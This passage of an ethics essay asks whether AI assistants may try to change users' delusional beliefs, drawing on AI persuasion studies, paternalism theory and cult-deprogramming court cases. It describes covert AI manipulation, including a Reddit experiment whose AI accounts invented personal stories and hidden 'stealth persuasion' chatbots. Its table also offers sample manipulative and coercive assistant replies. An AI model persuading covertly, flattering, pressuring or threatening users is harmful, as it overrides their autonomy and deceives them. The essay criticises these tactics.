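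An assistant's success in changing a belief is therefore poor evidence that the new belief is better. If the neighbours really are poisoning the man, a persuasive assistant might talk him out of a true belief, and he might find the conversation helpful.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well several leading models and human experts persuaded people in 18,978 conversations. The experts included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved people's political opinions 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average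 gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its effect also faded, from a shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

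### Why the results may not carry over to delusions

None of these experiments was designed to recruit people with delusions. Participants volunteered for paid online studies, and *Just the Facts* excluded anyone who failed attention checks or whose writing an automated screener flagged as incoherent. Such checks are sensible in a survey, but they probably exclude some of the most unwell people.

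The beliefs were different too. A model has a lot of information about the moon landings and the collapse of the World Trade Center, because thousands of people have written about them, but none about the man's neighbours. Evidence accounted for most of the drop in belief in the experiments, so an assistant arguing with him may have about as little effect as the AI did when it had no evidence to offer and belief fell by only 3.8 points. It could supply general facts, such as how rarely neighbours poison each other, but he already knows that his situation is unusual. The proof case is more promising, since the assistant can point to the exact line where the argument fails.

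Good evidence may not affect a delusion as it does a conspiracy belief. Resistance to contrary evidence is part of the usual definition of a delusion, and therapists who treat delusions tend to work slowly and with the patient's agreement. A user with a persecutory delusion might also conclude that the assistant is working for his persecutors. None of these experiments was designed to measure how often that happens or how it affects the person.

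The participants also agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to stay until the end. A user who has asked an assistant not to argue can close the window and look for a more agreeable chatbot, so the average effect on people who finish a conversation may poorly predict the effect on that user.

For some users, though, the experiments may understate an assistant's influence. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. The woman in the companion case trusts the assistant more than she trusts her family. If it told her plainly that it had been wrong to say it loved her, that might change her belief more than any stranger's argument would, but it might also devastate her. So the premise that the assistant can correct the belief is plausible for the proof case, unproven for the neighbour case and hard to judge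 for the companion case.

### Mill, Feinberg and the damaged bridge

Whether the harm outweighs the wrong of interfering depends on what makes interfering wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) offers three conditions for paternalism: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and does so only because it will benefit them. By this test, an assistant that declines to write the man's warning is not acting paternalistically if it does so to protect the neighbours. The same refusal would be harder to justify if its only purpose were to protect him from embarrassment.

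John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force or pressure against a sane adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for his own good. He did not oppose argument, though people often cite him against interference of every kind. He thought we may reason and plead with someone who is harming himself, and that our advice may be "even obtruded on him" so long as he makes the final decision. Mill would therefore have little objection to an assistant that disagrees with a user who would rather not hear it, unless it punished the user for not giving in.

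Mill's best-known exception concerns someone about to step onto a damaged bridge. If there's no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If they know about the damage and still want to cross, the bystander may only warn them, unless they are a child, delirious or otherwise unable to think properly.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg built a theory of soft paternalism on that exception. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not really the person's own, because they are misinformed, confused or not acting freely, or temporarily, to find out whether it is their own. Hard paternalism also permits interference with choices that are fully the person's own. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Feinberg's view that the state may prevent self-harming conduct when it is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when a temporary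 intervention is necessary.

A delusion looks like a good case for soft paternalism. The man wants to be safe from poison, and if nobody is poisoning him, the letter will not make him safer. But a warning corrects the ignorance of the man at the bridge, whereas people may have told this man many times that his neighbours are innocent. To justify interfering further, the soft paternalist has to say that the delusion itself makes the man's choice involuntary.

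That step is risky if the only sign of the delusion is that he rejects the evidence. Anyone who disagrees firmly enough would then lose the right to disagree. Deprogrammers reasoned this way when they said cults had brainwashed their converts. A safer version would require some sign of impairment apart from the belief, such as several nights without sleep, confused speech or a sudden change in how the person lives. Even then, the person may be able to make some decisions and not others.

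Soft paternalism is more useful to an assistant as a reason to ask the user to delay a decision. The amateur can have a computer check his proof before he resigns, and waiting a week would do him almost no harm. The assistant can ask him to wait without deciding whether he is deluded.

The prophet case needs a different distinction, between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. In the encyclopedia's example, a man is about to jump from a window. We may stop him if he thinks he will float to the ground. If he jumps because he believes in being spontaneous, someone who would interfere only with factual mistakes must let him go, which shows how demanding that position is. An assistant could ask the woman whether she expects God to protect her body during the fast or accepts the danger as part of the sacrifice. Her answer might not settle the matter, because "God will protect me" is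 both a prediction about her kidneys and an article of faith. But the assistant would learn whether information about fasting could be any use to her.

Some philosophers go further than Feinberg. Gerald Dworkin argued against Mill that interference for a person's own good can be justified in a significant range of cases. One way to defend this is to ask what people would agree to in advance. Someone who knew that he might one day become psychotic could well want an assistant to urge him to see a doctor. It's harder to imagine him agreeing to a long, secret effort to change his beliefs, run by a company that might be wrong about him.

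### Interfering for the sake of truth

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how someone forms beliefs, without their consent, in order to improve those beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991, using trials as an example. Judges often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors may give them too much weight. The jurors might prefer to hear everything, but they are more likely to reach a correct verdict without that information.

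Ahlstrom-Vij defends such practices on two conditions. The reasons for improving people's beliefs must not conflict with other reasons, such as respect for their rights, and the evidence must make it very likely that the practice improves some people's beliefs and worsens nobody's. The second condition is hard for an assistant to meet, because if it argues with everyone who seems deluded, it will sooner or later argue against a true belief, such as that of a user whose neighbours really are poisoning him.

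Forcing information on people can also be epistemic paternalism. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock counts doctors who tell patients test results they have asked not to hear. She also presents a dilemma for anyone who would interfere with a competent adult in this way. If true beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it sometimes justifies giving people false beliefs. A placebo, for example, works better if the patient doesn't know what it is. By the same reasoning, an assistant might tell the woman in the companion case that it loves her because this cheers her up. If true beliefs matter for their own sake, it seems implausible that they matter enough to override a competent adult's wishes. Hardly anyone would force a man to learn the truth about his neighbours if this would benefit no one.

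Bullock's argument is strong, but she restricts it to competent people, so it leaves out users whose illness has impaired their judgement about the subject. For everyone else, it suggests that an assistant should justify arguing against a belief by the belief's effect on the user's life, and that its reasons for not lying should not depend on lying being paternalistic.

Goldman measured improvement by true belief. In *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that other achievements matter too. If an assistant browbeat the man until he said that his neighbours were innocent, he might have a true belief, but he wouldn't understand why it was true and might lose it the next time one of them coughed.

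Joshi (2025) raises a further difficulty in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. A person's beliefs support one another, so interfering with one can distort his reasoning elsewhere. Suppose an assistant persuades the man that he is imagining the strange smell in his kitchen. He may be calmer about his neighbours and then ignore a gas leak. Joshi concludes that the paternalist has to know an unusual amount about what the other person believes and why. An assistant rarely knows that much about a frightened stranger after reading a few thousand words from him.

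### Freedom of thought

Opponents of interference can also appeal to human rights. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It lets states restrict how people act on a religion or belief, for instance to protect public safety or other people's rights, but not which beliefs they hold. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, confirmed in 1993 that the protection for holding beliefs has no exceptions and that states can't suspend it even in an emergency.

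Lawyers call the protected inner sphere the *forum internum*. If its protection is absolute, preventing harm cannot justify interfering with it, and the argument's last premise fails however dangerous the belief is. But the man's letter is an act, so a state may prohibit threats in it without interfering with his beliefs.

An absolute right can't forbid every influence on thought, or teaching and advertising would violate it, so it has to forbid particular means. The treaty prohibits coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have a religion or belief of his choice. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes not having to reveal one's thoughts, not being punished for them, not having others impermissibly alter them, and living in conditions that support free thinking. He suggested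 considering consent, concealment, imbalances of power and harm when deciding whether an alteration is impermissible.

An assistant that openly disagrees with the man does badly on consent and on power, since it knows far more than he does and never gets tired, but it does well on concealment. An assistant that tries to weaken his belief while pretending to discuss his sleep does badly on all three. Shaheed doesn't weight the factors, so they are more useful for ranking these two replies than for deciding whether the open one is acceptable.

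The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz has argued for a separate right to mental integrity or mental self-determination. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), he and Reinhard Merkel distinguish influences that a person perceives and can think about, such as a speech, from influences that act on the brain more directly, such as a drug in a drink. They regard the direct kind as much harder to justify. A chatbot has only words and images, so most of what it does is of the first kind. Critics reply that the route matters less than the effect, and that a lie can do more damage than a mild drug. The distinction also does little to separate honest arguments from flattery, which is what an assistant most needs to do.

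None of this binds a private company directly, because the treaty places its duties on states, which must not interfere with thought and must protect people from interference by others. A state could meet the second duty by regulating assistants. The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) ask companies to respect human rights everywhere they operate, but they aren't a treaty and no court enforces them as such. Users also have a right to receive information, and it would be odd if a right to free thought required an assistant to hide its opinion from them. Governments should be more careful than companies here, since ordering chatbots to correct certain beliefs would bring the state itself into the sphere of thought that the treaty protects.

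### Four ways to change a mind

The arguments from liberty and from freedom of thought both depend more on how an assistant influences someone than on whether it does. An assistant could try to change the man's mind in at least four ways.

| Method | How it works | Sample reply in the neighbour case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons that the speaker honestly thinks are good, and leaves the person to weigh them | "Old pipes can make water taste metallic, and a laboratory could test a sample." |
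| Pressure | Makes it tiring or unpleasant to keep disagreeing, without adding a reason | "That's the fifth time I've told you. Can you admit yet that they're innocent?" |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or exploits the person's reasoning instead of engaging it | "Someone as clever as you would never fall for an idea like this." |
| Coercion | Threatens to make the person worse off unless he gives in | "Say you no longer believe this, or I'll delete everything you've saved here." |

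Philosophers disagree about the definition of manipulation. Some think it must be hidden, but flattery and guilt can work on people who notice them. Robert Noggle proposes that manipulators try to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider faulty. This explains why frightening someone is sometimes fair. Telling the woman in the prophet case that a long fast can stop her heart may scare her, but the fear fits the danger. Telling her that her congregation will despise her if she collapses, without any reason to think so, would be manipulation.

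A manipulator can use true statements and aim at a true conclusion. To lead the man to a sane conclusion, an assistant might tell him only about tenants who ruined their lives with false accusations and leave out every real poisoning. Chandra and colleagues' truthful but sycophantic chatbot selected facts in a similar way, but its selection supported a false conclusion.

Refusing to write the warning is not coercion, because the man isn't entitled to help with it and the refusal doesn't depend on what he believes. The assistant would come closer to coercion if it refused to help with his rent application until he conceded that his neighbours were innocent. He could expect that help anyway, so the assistant would be withholding it to pressure him.

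A covert experiment on Reddit shows how good arguments can be part of an attempt to manipulate people. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply to people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their summary of the results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the accounts replied to 1,061 posts over four months. The researchers analysed the 478 posts that had not been deleted. Posters publicly credited 17% of the AI's ordinary replies with changing their view, compared with 18% of its replies that used personal details inferred from the poster's history and about 3% of comments by people.

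Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the forum's moderators, who said the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The posters had consented to persuasion by asking for counterarguments, but not to taking part in an experiment or hearing invented life stories, which gave the arguments unearned authority. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the team decided not to publish. The success rates are also less impressive than they look, because awarding credit on a debating forum is a small gesture and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

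Hidden influence was much less effective in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 American voters into three groups. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against the opinions of users in one group on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening, while the other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. Each member of one of these two groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

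Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, an effect that could easily be zero, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The hidden argument had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of that group never encountered it. But those who did also changed their views little, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a full discussion.

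The result can't show that covert steering would be harmless for a deluded user, because the man may bring up his neighbours every day, whereas people seldom mention basic income. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign but less than half that of the open conversation. Participants in the hidden-argument group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A man who already thinks people are plotting against him would probably react much worse to discovering such bias.

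### Does plain disagreement need permission?

One view is that open disagreement needs no paternalist justification. When the assistant tells the man "I don't think your neighbours are poisoning you", it reports its own assessment, which he remains free to ignore. Mill's permission to argue and ordinary honesty both support this view.

Honesty doesn't justify repetition, because the man knows what the assistant thinks after the first reply. A fifth adds only discomfort, unless it contains a new fact such as a laboratory result. Honesty also doesn't justify making help depend on a concession, which is bargaining, or steering him covertly or handing him to another model without telling him, since both conceal what the assistant is doing.

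The view is incomplete, however, because an honest act can still be paternalistic. Bullock counts it as paternalism when a doctor tells a patient an unwanted test result for the patient's own epistemic good. An honest assistant must not mislead the man about its opinion, but it doesn't have to volunteer that opinion every time. If he writes "I know you think I'm wrong, but please don't argue", the assistant has no false impression to correct. It then needs another reason to keep disagreeing, such as danger to him or to the neighbours.

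A more serious objection is that a highly persuasive machine puts pressure on a user just by disagreeing. A friend who says "I doubt it" offers one opinion among many, but an assistant can add three hundred words written for the user and full of claims he can't check. In *Just the Facts*, a single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and that the share of false claims barely affected whether people felt their partner had made things up. If people respond to the number of claims, a long, honest reply may overwhelm their judgement instead of informing it.

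The objection is right about long replies, but it doesn't follow that the assistant should say nothing. If its own earlier messages encouraged the belief, silence leaves their influence in place. Since the AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when it wrote about 55 words at a time at human speed, an assistant can choose to be about as persuasive as a well-informed person when it disagrees. That is still quite persuasive, but the man can more easily resist it or ask for more. The assistant could write, "I don't think your neighbours are poisoning you. I won't keep arguing about it, but I can explain why if you'd like."

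## Coercion: the forced deprogramming of religious converts

### What deprogrammers did

American families began paying for deprogramming in the 1970s. The practice started with Ted Patrick, a community worker in San Diego with no clinical training. In 1971 recruiters for the Children of God, a new Christian movement, approached his teenage son. Patrick joined the group for a few days to see how it worked, decided that it was hypnotising its recruits and began taking young people back for their parents. Many other new movements were growing at the time. The court cases most often involve the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose members the press called Moonies.

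Patrick's teams seized people, sometimes in the street, and held them for days or weeks without ever leaving them alone. They cut back the captives' food and sleep, shouted at them and destroyed things they held sacred. In 1980 Patrick claimed that families had hired him more than 2,000 times. Courts eventually convicted him of several felonies connected with kidnapping and false imprisonment.

Carol Giambalvo, who worked in the anti-cult movement in the 1980s and later moved to voluntary methods, gave a milder account, though it still involved holding adults against their will. She said that families more often held the person at home, in a cabin or in a motel room than abducted them, and that beatings, handcuffs and sexual abuse occurred in only a minority of cases.

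Sylvia Buford, an associate of Patrick's, described five stages of a successful deprogramming:

1. The deprogrammers discredit the group's leader.
2. They point out contradictions between what the group teaches and what it does, for instance by asking how the leader can preach love while exploiting people.
3. The captive reaches a breaking point, begins to accept the deprogrammers' position and doubts the group.
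4. He voices his own criticisms of the group.
5. He identifies with the deprogrammers and thinks as an opponent of the group.

The first two stages could be part of any open argument, including one with an assistant, but the captive could not leave before the third. The fifth stage also goes beyond restoring his independence, because he ends up siding with the deprogrammers.

### The argument that force restores freedom

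Deprogrammers admitted that they were overriding what the convert said he wanted, but denied that he really wanted it. They argued that a refusal deserves respect only if the person is free to choose, and that the religious group had removed this freedom through deception, exhaustion, isolation and constant pressure. They concluded that confining him until the influence wore off would restore that freedom. This is a form of soft paternalism, and its weak point is the claim that the group had removed the convert's freedom.

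In Patrick's version of that claim, recruiters hypnotised people with brainwaves from their eyes and fingertips. More serious defenders relied on research into American prisoners of the Korean War, whose captors had tried to change their political views. They called the process "coercive persuasion" or, more popularly, brainwashing.

Some groups did deceive their recruits. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California took the facts in the light most favourable to two former members of the Unification Church. By that account, two people at a San Francisco bus stop invited David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, to dinner with their "international community" in January 1979. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night they took him to a rural camp, where lectures, exercise and discussion filled each day and a member went with him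 even to the bathroom. On his twelfth day of group activity, he learned that he was with the Unification Church. He stayed, gave it $6,000 and became a member. Tracy Leal, 19, asked directly whether the group were Moonies. Members denied it, and she learned the truth 22 days after meeting them.

Parents of converts said they hardly recognised their children. In the case that led to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), Barbara Underwood's father testified that his 25-year-old daughter had once been curious about all kinds of political and social ideas but now cared about almost nothing but the church. He said she spent many hours a day raising money for it in return for minimal food and somewhere to put a sleeping bag. Parents' fears became harder to dismiss in November 1978, when more than 900 members of another movement, Peoples Temple, died at Jonestown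 in Guyana, most of them from cyanide poisoning.

The legal scholar Richard Delgado made the most careful version of the argument in a 1977 article. Valid consent requires both knowledge and capacity, and he argued that a convert never has both at once. At the first dinner, the convert can think clearly but doesn't know who is recruiting him. By the time he finds out, weeks of lectures and little sleep have weakened his judgement.

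Some people who were forcibly deprogrammed were grateful afterwards. Molko and Leal both left the Unification Church after deprogrammers abducted them, and then sued the church. A former director of one of its training camps testified in *Katz* that he would not have left on his own, because the group had taught him to treat every doubt as his own failing. If he was right, such a person might never ask for help, however long others waited.

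### Replies from people who studied the groups

The sociologist Eileen Barker studied what happened to more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join the church, and most of those who joined left within two years. The psychiatrist Saul Levine, who studied hundreds of young people in radical groups, found that about 90% returned home within two years.

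These figures rule out an irresistible technique. They also mean that parents who waited had good odds of seeing their child leave. Pressure may still have overwhelmed some of those who stayed, and two years is long enough to abandon a degree or lose one's savings. But deprogrammers had no reliable way to identify the converts who would never have left on their own.

The sociologist James Richardson objected that the brainwashing theory portrayed converts as too passive. He argued that many were looking for a new way of life, and that they joined, stayed and left for a mix of ordinary reasons. The psychologist Dick Anthony re-examined the prisoner-of-war research. The captors in Korea had complete physical control but made few lasting converts, and only 21 American prisoners refused to go home at the end of the war. Anthony concluded that the research explained how captors get compliance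 from people who can't leave, but didn't show that talk alone could remove someone's will. If he was right, the research applies better to deprogramming, where converts were held in motel rooms, than to the church's camp.

In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a task force's report on cult persuasion because it lacked scientific rigour. The psychologist Margaret Singer, who led the task force, was also one of the experts who supported Molko and Leal.

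A deprogrammed convert's gratitude is hard to interpret. Levine argued that deprogramming works only if the captive comes to believe that he joined against his will, so a grateful convert may have learned to describe his past as the deprogrammers do. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left controversial movements voluntarily. Only 9% said they had been duped or brainwashed, while 67% felt wiser for the experience. People who leave unaided may have had an easier time in the group, so they aren't a perfect comparison for people who were deprogrammed. Still, Wright's findings are a reason not to treat a deprogrammed person's account as proof that he needed rescuing.

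Robert Shapiro, another legal writer, accepted that deception could lead to a conversion but thought it seldom justified undoing one. The dissenting judge in *Molko* quoted his view that a convert who discovers the deception can still make the belief his own if he can evaluate his commitment. Shapiro asked whether the convert could now reconsider, while Delgado had asked about his knowledge and capacity when he joined. Shapiro's question is easier to answer fairly, because someone can tell the convert the truth and listen to his response.

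### Parents who asked a court for custody

Some parents wanted legal authority before they had their adult child deprogrammed. In California they could ask a judge to make them temporary conservators, with control over where the child lived. The law allowed this for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". Lawmakers had written such language mainly to protect old or confused people from swindlers.

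In *Katz*, parents sought such orders over five adult members of the Unification Church. The hearing took more than two weeks. The parents' psychiatrist had interviewed each member for about an hour and a quarter. He reported fixed child-like smiles, a limited vocabulary and poor memories of childhood, which he attributed to coercive persuasion. But he testified that one member, Underwood, was not psychotic and had no standard psychiatric diagnosis. A psychologist working with him thought the members' drawings resembled those of prisoners of war. Experts on the other side found no illness and said the members' experiences usually accompany religious devotion.

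The trial judge granted the orders and said he had been influenced by "the love here of a parent for his child". The California Court of Appeal set aside the orders for the two members who still opposed them, on three grounds.

The first ground was vagueness. A court can determine whether a swindler has taken someone's property, but advertisers and salesmen try to influence everyone, and there is no agreed truth against which to judge deception about religion. The second ground was that the state could not take away an adult's freedom for treatment unless he was "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide himself with food, clothing or shelter. If brainwashing had made someone ill, the parents would have to use mental health law, with its protections. The judges wrote that requiring less would be "to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". The third ground was religious freedom,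 because a court that asks whether faith or coercion changed someone's life is already judging the faith.

The other three members had recanted during the case, after spending time in their parents' custody, and the court dismissed their petitions. The lawyers Underwood had fired told the court they could not tell whether she had acted freely.

Legislators in at least nine states tried to give families the legal route to deprogramming that the California judges had refused them. New York's legislature passed bills to do this in 1980 and 1981, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both because they violated religious and other constitutional freedoms. The bills in other states failed. Without such a law, a family that wanted to hold an adult had to persuade a court that he was seriously ill, or take him without a court order and risk a lawsuit.

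### Captives who later agreed

One family that took that risk won in the Supreme Court of Minnesota, in *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980). Their daughter, Susan Peterson, was a 21-year-old student who belonged to a group called The Way. Her grades had fallen, and she had sold her car to help pay her contributions. In May 1976 her father picked her up from college and, instead of driving her home, took her to a house where a deprogrammer was waiting. She spent most of the first two days curled up on a bed, crying and plugging her ears.

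On the third day her mood changed. Over the next two weeks she went roller-skating, played softball in view of two police officers and flew to Ohio. She told nobody that she was a prisoner, not even an FBI agent who came to check on her safety. On the sixteenth day her parents asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, walked outside and waved down a police car. She went back to her fiancé and The Way, and then sued.

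The jury rejected her claim of false imprisonment, and the court upheld the verdict. She had been free to leave for at least thirteen days. The majority treated her later cooperation as consent to the first three days, reasoning that the group had impaired her ability to consent and that deprogramming had restored it. It held that parents who reasonably believe that a cult has impaired their adult child's judgement are not liable for restricting her movements if she "at some juncture assents". Two other defendants still had to pay a total of $10,002 for inflicting emotional distress.

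Two judges dissented on the imprisonment claim. Justice Wahl pointed out that good intentions are no defence to false imprisonment and that the father admitted his daughter had not gone willingly. Justice Otis added that a captive may assent because she is exhausted, and perhaps only until she recovers her composure.

The majority was also inconsistent about which of Susan's views counted. It let her attitude in the second week stand as her view of the first, because by then she was "like her old self". But it gave no such authority to her view in the third week, when she rejected the whole episode. In effect, it treated her agreement with her parents as the sign that she was free.

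Other captives only pretended to agree. Deprogrammers abducted William Eilers and his pregnant wife outside a clinic, and after several days he pretended to consent, hoping to escape. In *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), a federal judge in Minnesota ruled that his apparent consent was no defence and that the deprogrammers had falsely imprisoned him as a matter of law, since he, unlike Peterson, had never been free to leave.

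The best-known case of a convert pretending to be persuaded is Jason Scott's, described in *Scott v. Ross* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1998). Scott was 18 and belonged to a Pentecostal congregation near Seattle that his mother, Kathy Tonkin, had left. She hired the deprogrammer Rick Ross, who had already persuaded her two younger sons to leave the church. According to *Cult Expert Must Pay* in Phoenix New Times, Ross watched as three men handcuffed Scott, taped his mouth and put him in a van. They held him in a rented beach house while Ross argued with him about religion.

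After four days Scott pretended to weep with remorse. Ross, an experienced deprogrammer who had watched him for days, mistook the act for a real change of mind and was so pleased that he took Scott to dinner with his family to celebrate. Scott went to the restroom alone, ran out and called the police.

### The damages that ended the practice in America

A criminal jury acquitted Ross of unlawful imprisonment, and two of his helpers pleaded guilty to coercion. Scott then sued, and in 1995 a civil jury awarded him $875,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages were $2.5 million against Ross, $250,000 against each of two helpers and $1 million against the Cult Awareness Network, an organisation that advised worried families. One of its volunteers, Shirley Landa, had referred Tonkin to Ross. The network also owed a tenth of the compensation, which brought its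 total to $1,087,500, according to The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999).

The network argued that its official policy forbade involuntary deprogramming. The appeal judges upheld the award because the network's members routinely referred families to deprogrammers, including Ross, and the network knew how he worked. One judge dissented, and another later objected that the network, which had four paid employees, had not known about or authorised the referral. The Church of Scientology was a longstanding enemy of the network, and a Scientologist lawyer had represented Scott. When the network went bankrupt, people linked to the church acquired its name and telephone number.

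Scott later reconciled with his mother and in 1996 settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services. *The Crisis of the U.S. Anti-Cult Movement* (1999), published by CESNUR, a centre that studies new religions and welcomed the judgment, says that Scott changed his mind several times about his deprogramming. What happened at the beach house was wrong however he later felt about it. But his shifting views are another reason to doubt any rule that allows holding someone if he is eventually grateful.

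After the verdict, deprogramming almost disappeared in the United States, and most practitioners turned to exit counselling, which the person is free to leave.

### Suing the group for deception

*Molko* concerned whether former members could sue the church itself. The church argued that Molko and Leal had joined after learning its name, so the earlier lies no longer mattered. They replied that by then the indoctrination had left them unable to refuse.

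The Supreme Court of California allowed their fraud claims to go to trial. It found that experts disagreed enough about whether brainwashing exists to leave the question to a jury. It distinguished *Katz* because these plaintiffs objected to conduct, the lies that brought them into the camp, and were not asking anyone to judge or remove a current believer's faith. Unlike a novice who enters a monastery, Molko had not known what kind of life he was choosing. The judges also rejected the alternative of letting families deprogram people by force, because it would burden religion much more than a lawsuit would.

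The dissenting judge thought that the majority had allowed the question of brainwashing back into the case under another name. Molko had expressed doubts, threatened to hit a member who was following him, and discussed the deception before deciding to stay. This is strong evidence against the most extreme version of the theory, in which converts become robots. It doesn't excuse the recruiters' lies, because a person who thinks perfectly well can still be deceived.

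### Spain and Japan

In Spain, the authorities themselves took part. In June 1984 Catalan police arrested members of a group whose relatives accused it of breaking up families and encouraging prostitution. A judge released them, told the police to hand them to their families, and suggested that the adults voluntarily enter a psychiatric centre. Instead, officers drove them to a hotel outside Barcelona, where wooden planks covered the windows and guards kept them in their rooms for the first three days. According to the captives, a psychologist and a psychiatrist then tried to deprogram them. They left after ten days and immediately filed a criminal complaint.

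Spanish courts acquitted the officials because their motives were good and they feared that the members might kill themselves. Seven of the members took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which agreed to hear the complaints of six. In *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), the court found unanimously that Spain had violated their right to liberty. It held that even a real danger of suicide would not have justified detention on that scale without any legal basis. The court awarded each of the six 250,000 pesetas, about €1,500.

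The applicants had also complained that the deprogramming violated their freedom of thought and religion. The court found it unnecessary to examine this complaint separately because the detention was already unlawful. It therefore did not rule on whether officials may press an adult to abandon a belief when that person is free to leave, which is closer to what an assistant would do.

The longest known confinement was in Japan, where relatives of Toru Goto, a member of the Unification Church, held him in apartments for more than twelve years, from September 1995 until February 2008. He did not give up his faith. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone. Goto sued, and in 2014 the Tokyo High Court ordered his relatives to pay 22 million yen, then about $190,000, and held a deprogrammer and a pastor jointly liable for part of it. Japan's Supreme Court let the judgment stand in 2015.

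In March 2025 the Tokyo District Court also ruled against the church, ordering its dissolution as a religious corporation because of how it had obtained donations. As in *Molko*, the court could act against a group's harmful conduct without letting anyone force its members to change their beliefs.

### Whoever pays chooses the target

The argument for deprogramming applies to any change in a relative that someone blames on other people's influence, whether or not the change is religious. In 1980 the parents of Susan Wirth, a 35-year-old teacher in San Francisco, paid $27,000 to have her taken from the street. She belonged to left-wing political groups, including one against the death penalty. Her captors gagged her, kept her handcuffed to a bed for two weeks, denied her food and water and repeatedly threatened her. She kept her political views and spoke out against deprogramming.

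A year later, the parents of Stephanie Riethmiller, a young woman in Ohio, paid deprogrammers $8,000 to end her relationship with another woman. Patrick had referred the parents to them. Riethmiller said that her captors held her for seven days, lectured her constantly about the evils of homosexuality and repeatedly raped her. The criminal trial ended mostly in acquittals, and her civil suit failed. In 1990 an Amish man hired deprogrammers to bring his wife back from a more liberal sect.

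None of these targets could show that they hadn't been brainwashed, because under the theory, arguing meant that the group still controlled them and agreeing meant that the treatment had worked. The people who applied the theory were also paid only when they decided that someone needed deprogramming. Bitter Winter, a magazine hostile to the anti-cult movement, says that nobody at the Cult Awareness Network had heard of Scott's church when his mother called.

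The families' sincerity did not protect the converts. Tonkin believed that Ross had saved her younger sons, and she still called Ross "a professional" six years after Scott's abduction. Wirth's parents may have been just as sincere. A loving relative can notice that someone has changed, but finds it hard to judge whether that person is ill or simply disagrees with them.

An assistant that let whoever pays for the account choose which beliefs it tries to change would have the same fault. Suppose the brother of the woman in the prophet case pays for her subscription and asks the assistant to talk her out of her church. He may know useful things, such as whether she has stopped drinking water, but paying for the account and worrying about her don't give him authority over her religion.

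### What an assistant could do that resembles confinement

Most of these cases depended on physical confinement, which an assistant can't impose. Leal argued that the church had imprisoned her even without this, because she had come to believe that her family would be damned if she left. The California court rejected her claim because she could have left at any time and the law protects threats of divine punishment as religious speech. By that standard, a chatbot can't imprison a user through what it writes.

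Confinement gave deprogrammers several advantages. Their captives could not end the argument or consult anyone else, and they could get back something they needed only by agreeing. An assistant can create weaker versions of each advantage without confining the user.

| What deprogrammers did | An assistant's nearest equivalent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held someone until he recanted | Withholding unrelated help until the user gives up the belief | He can usually go elsewhere, unless his work or records depend on the service |
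| Kept someone with him day and night | Returning to the belief in every conversation, using stored notes | He can close the window, but the assistant never tires |
| Cut him off from fellow believers | Urging him to avoid everyone who shares the belief | It can only advise, and he may ignore it |
| Used his tie to his family to get him into the room | Using his attachment to the assistant to make him agree | It may have created the attachment itself |

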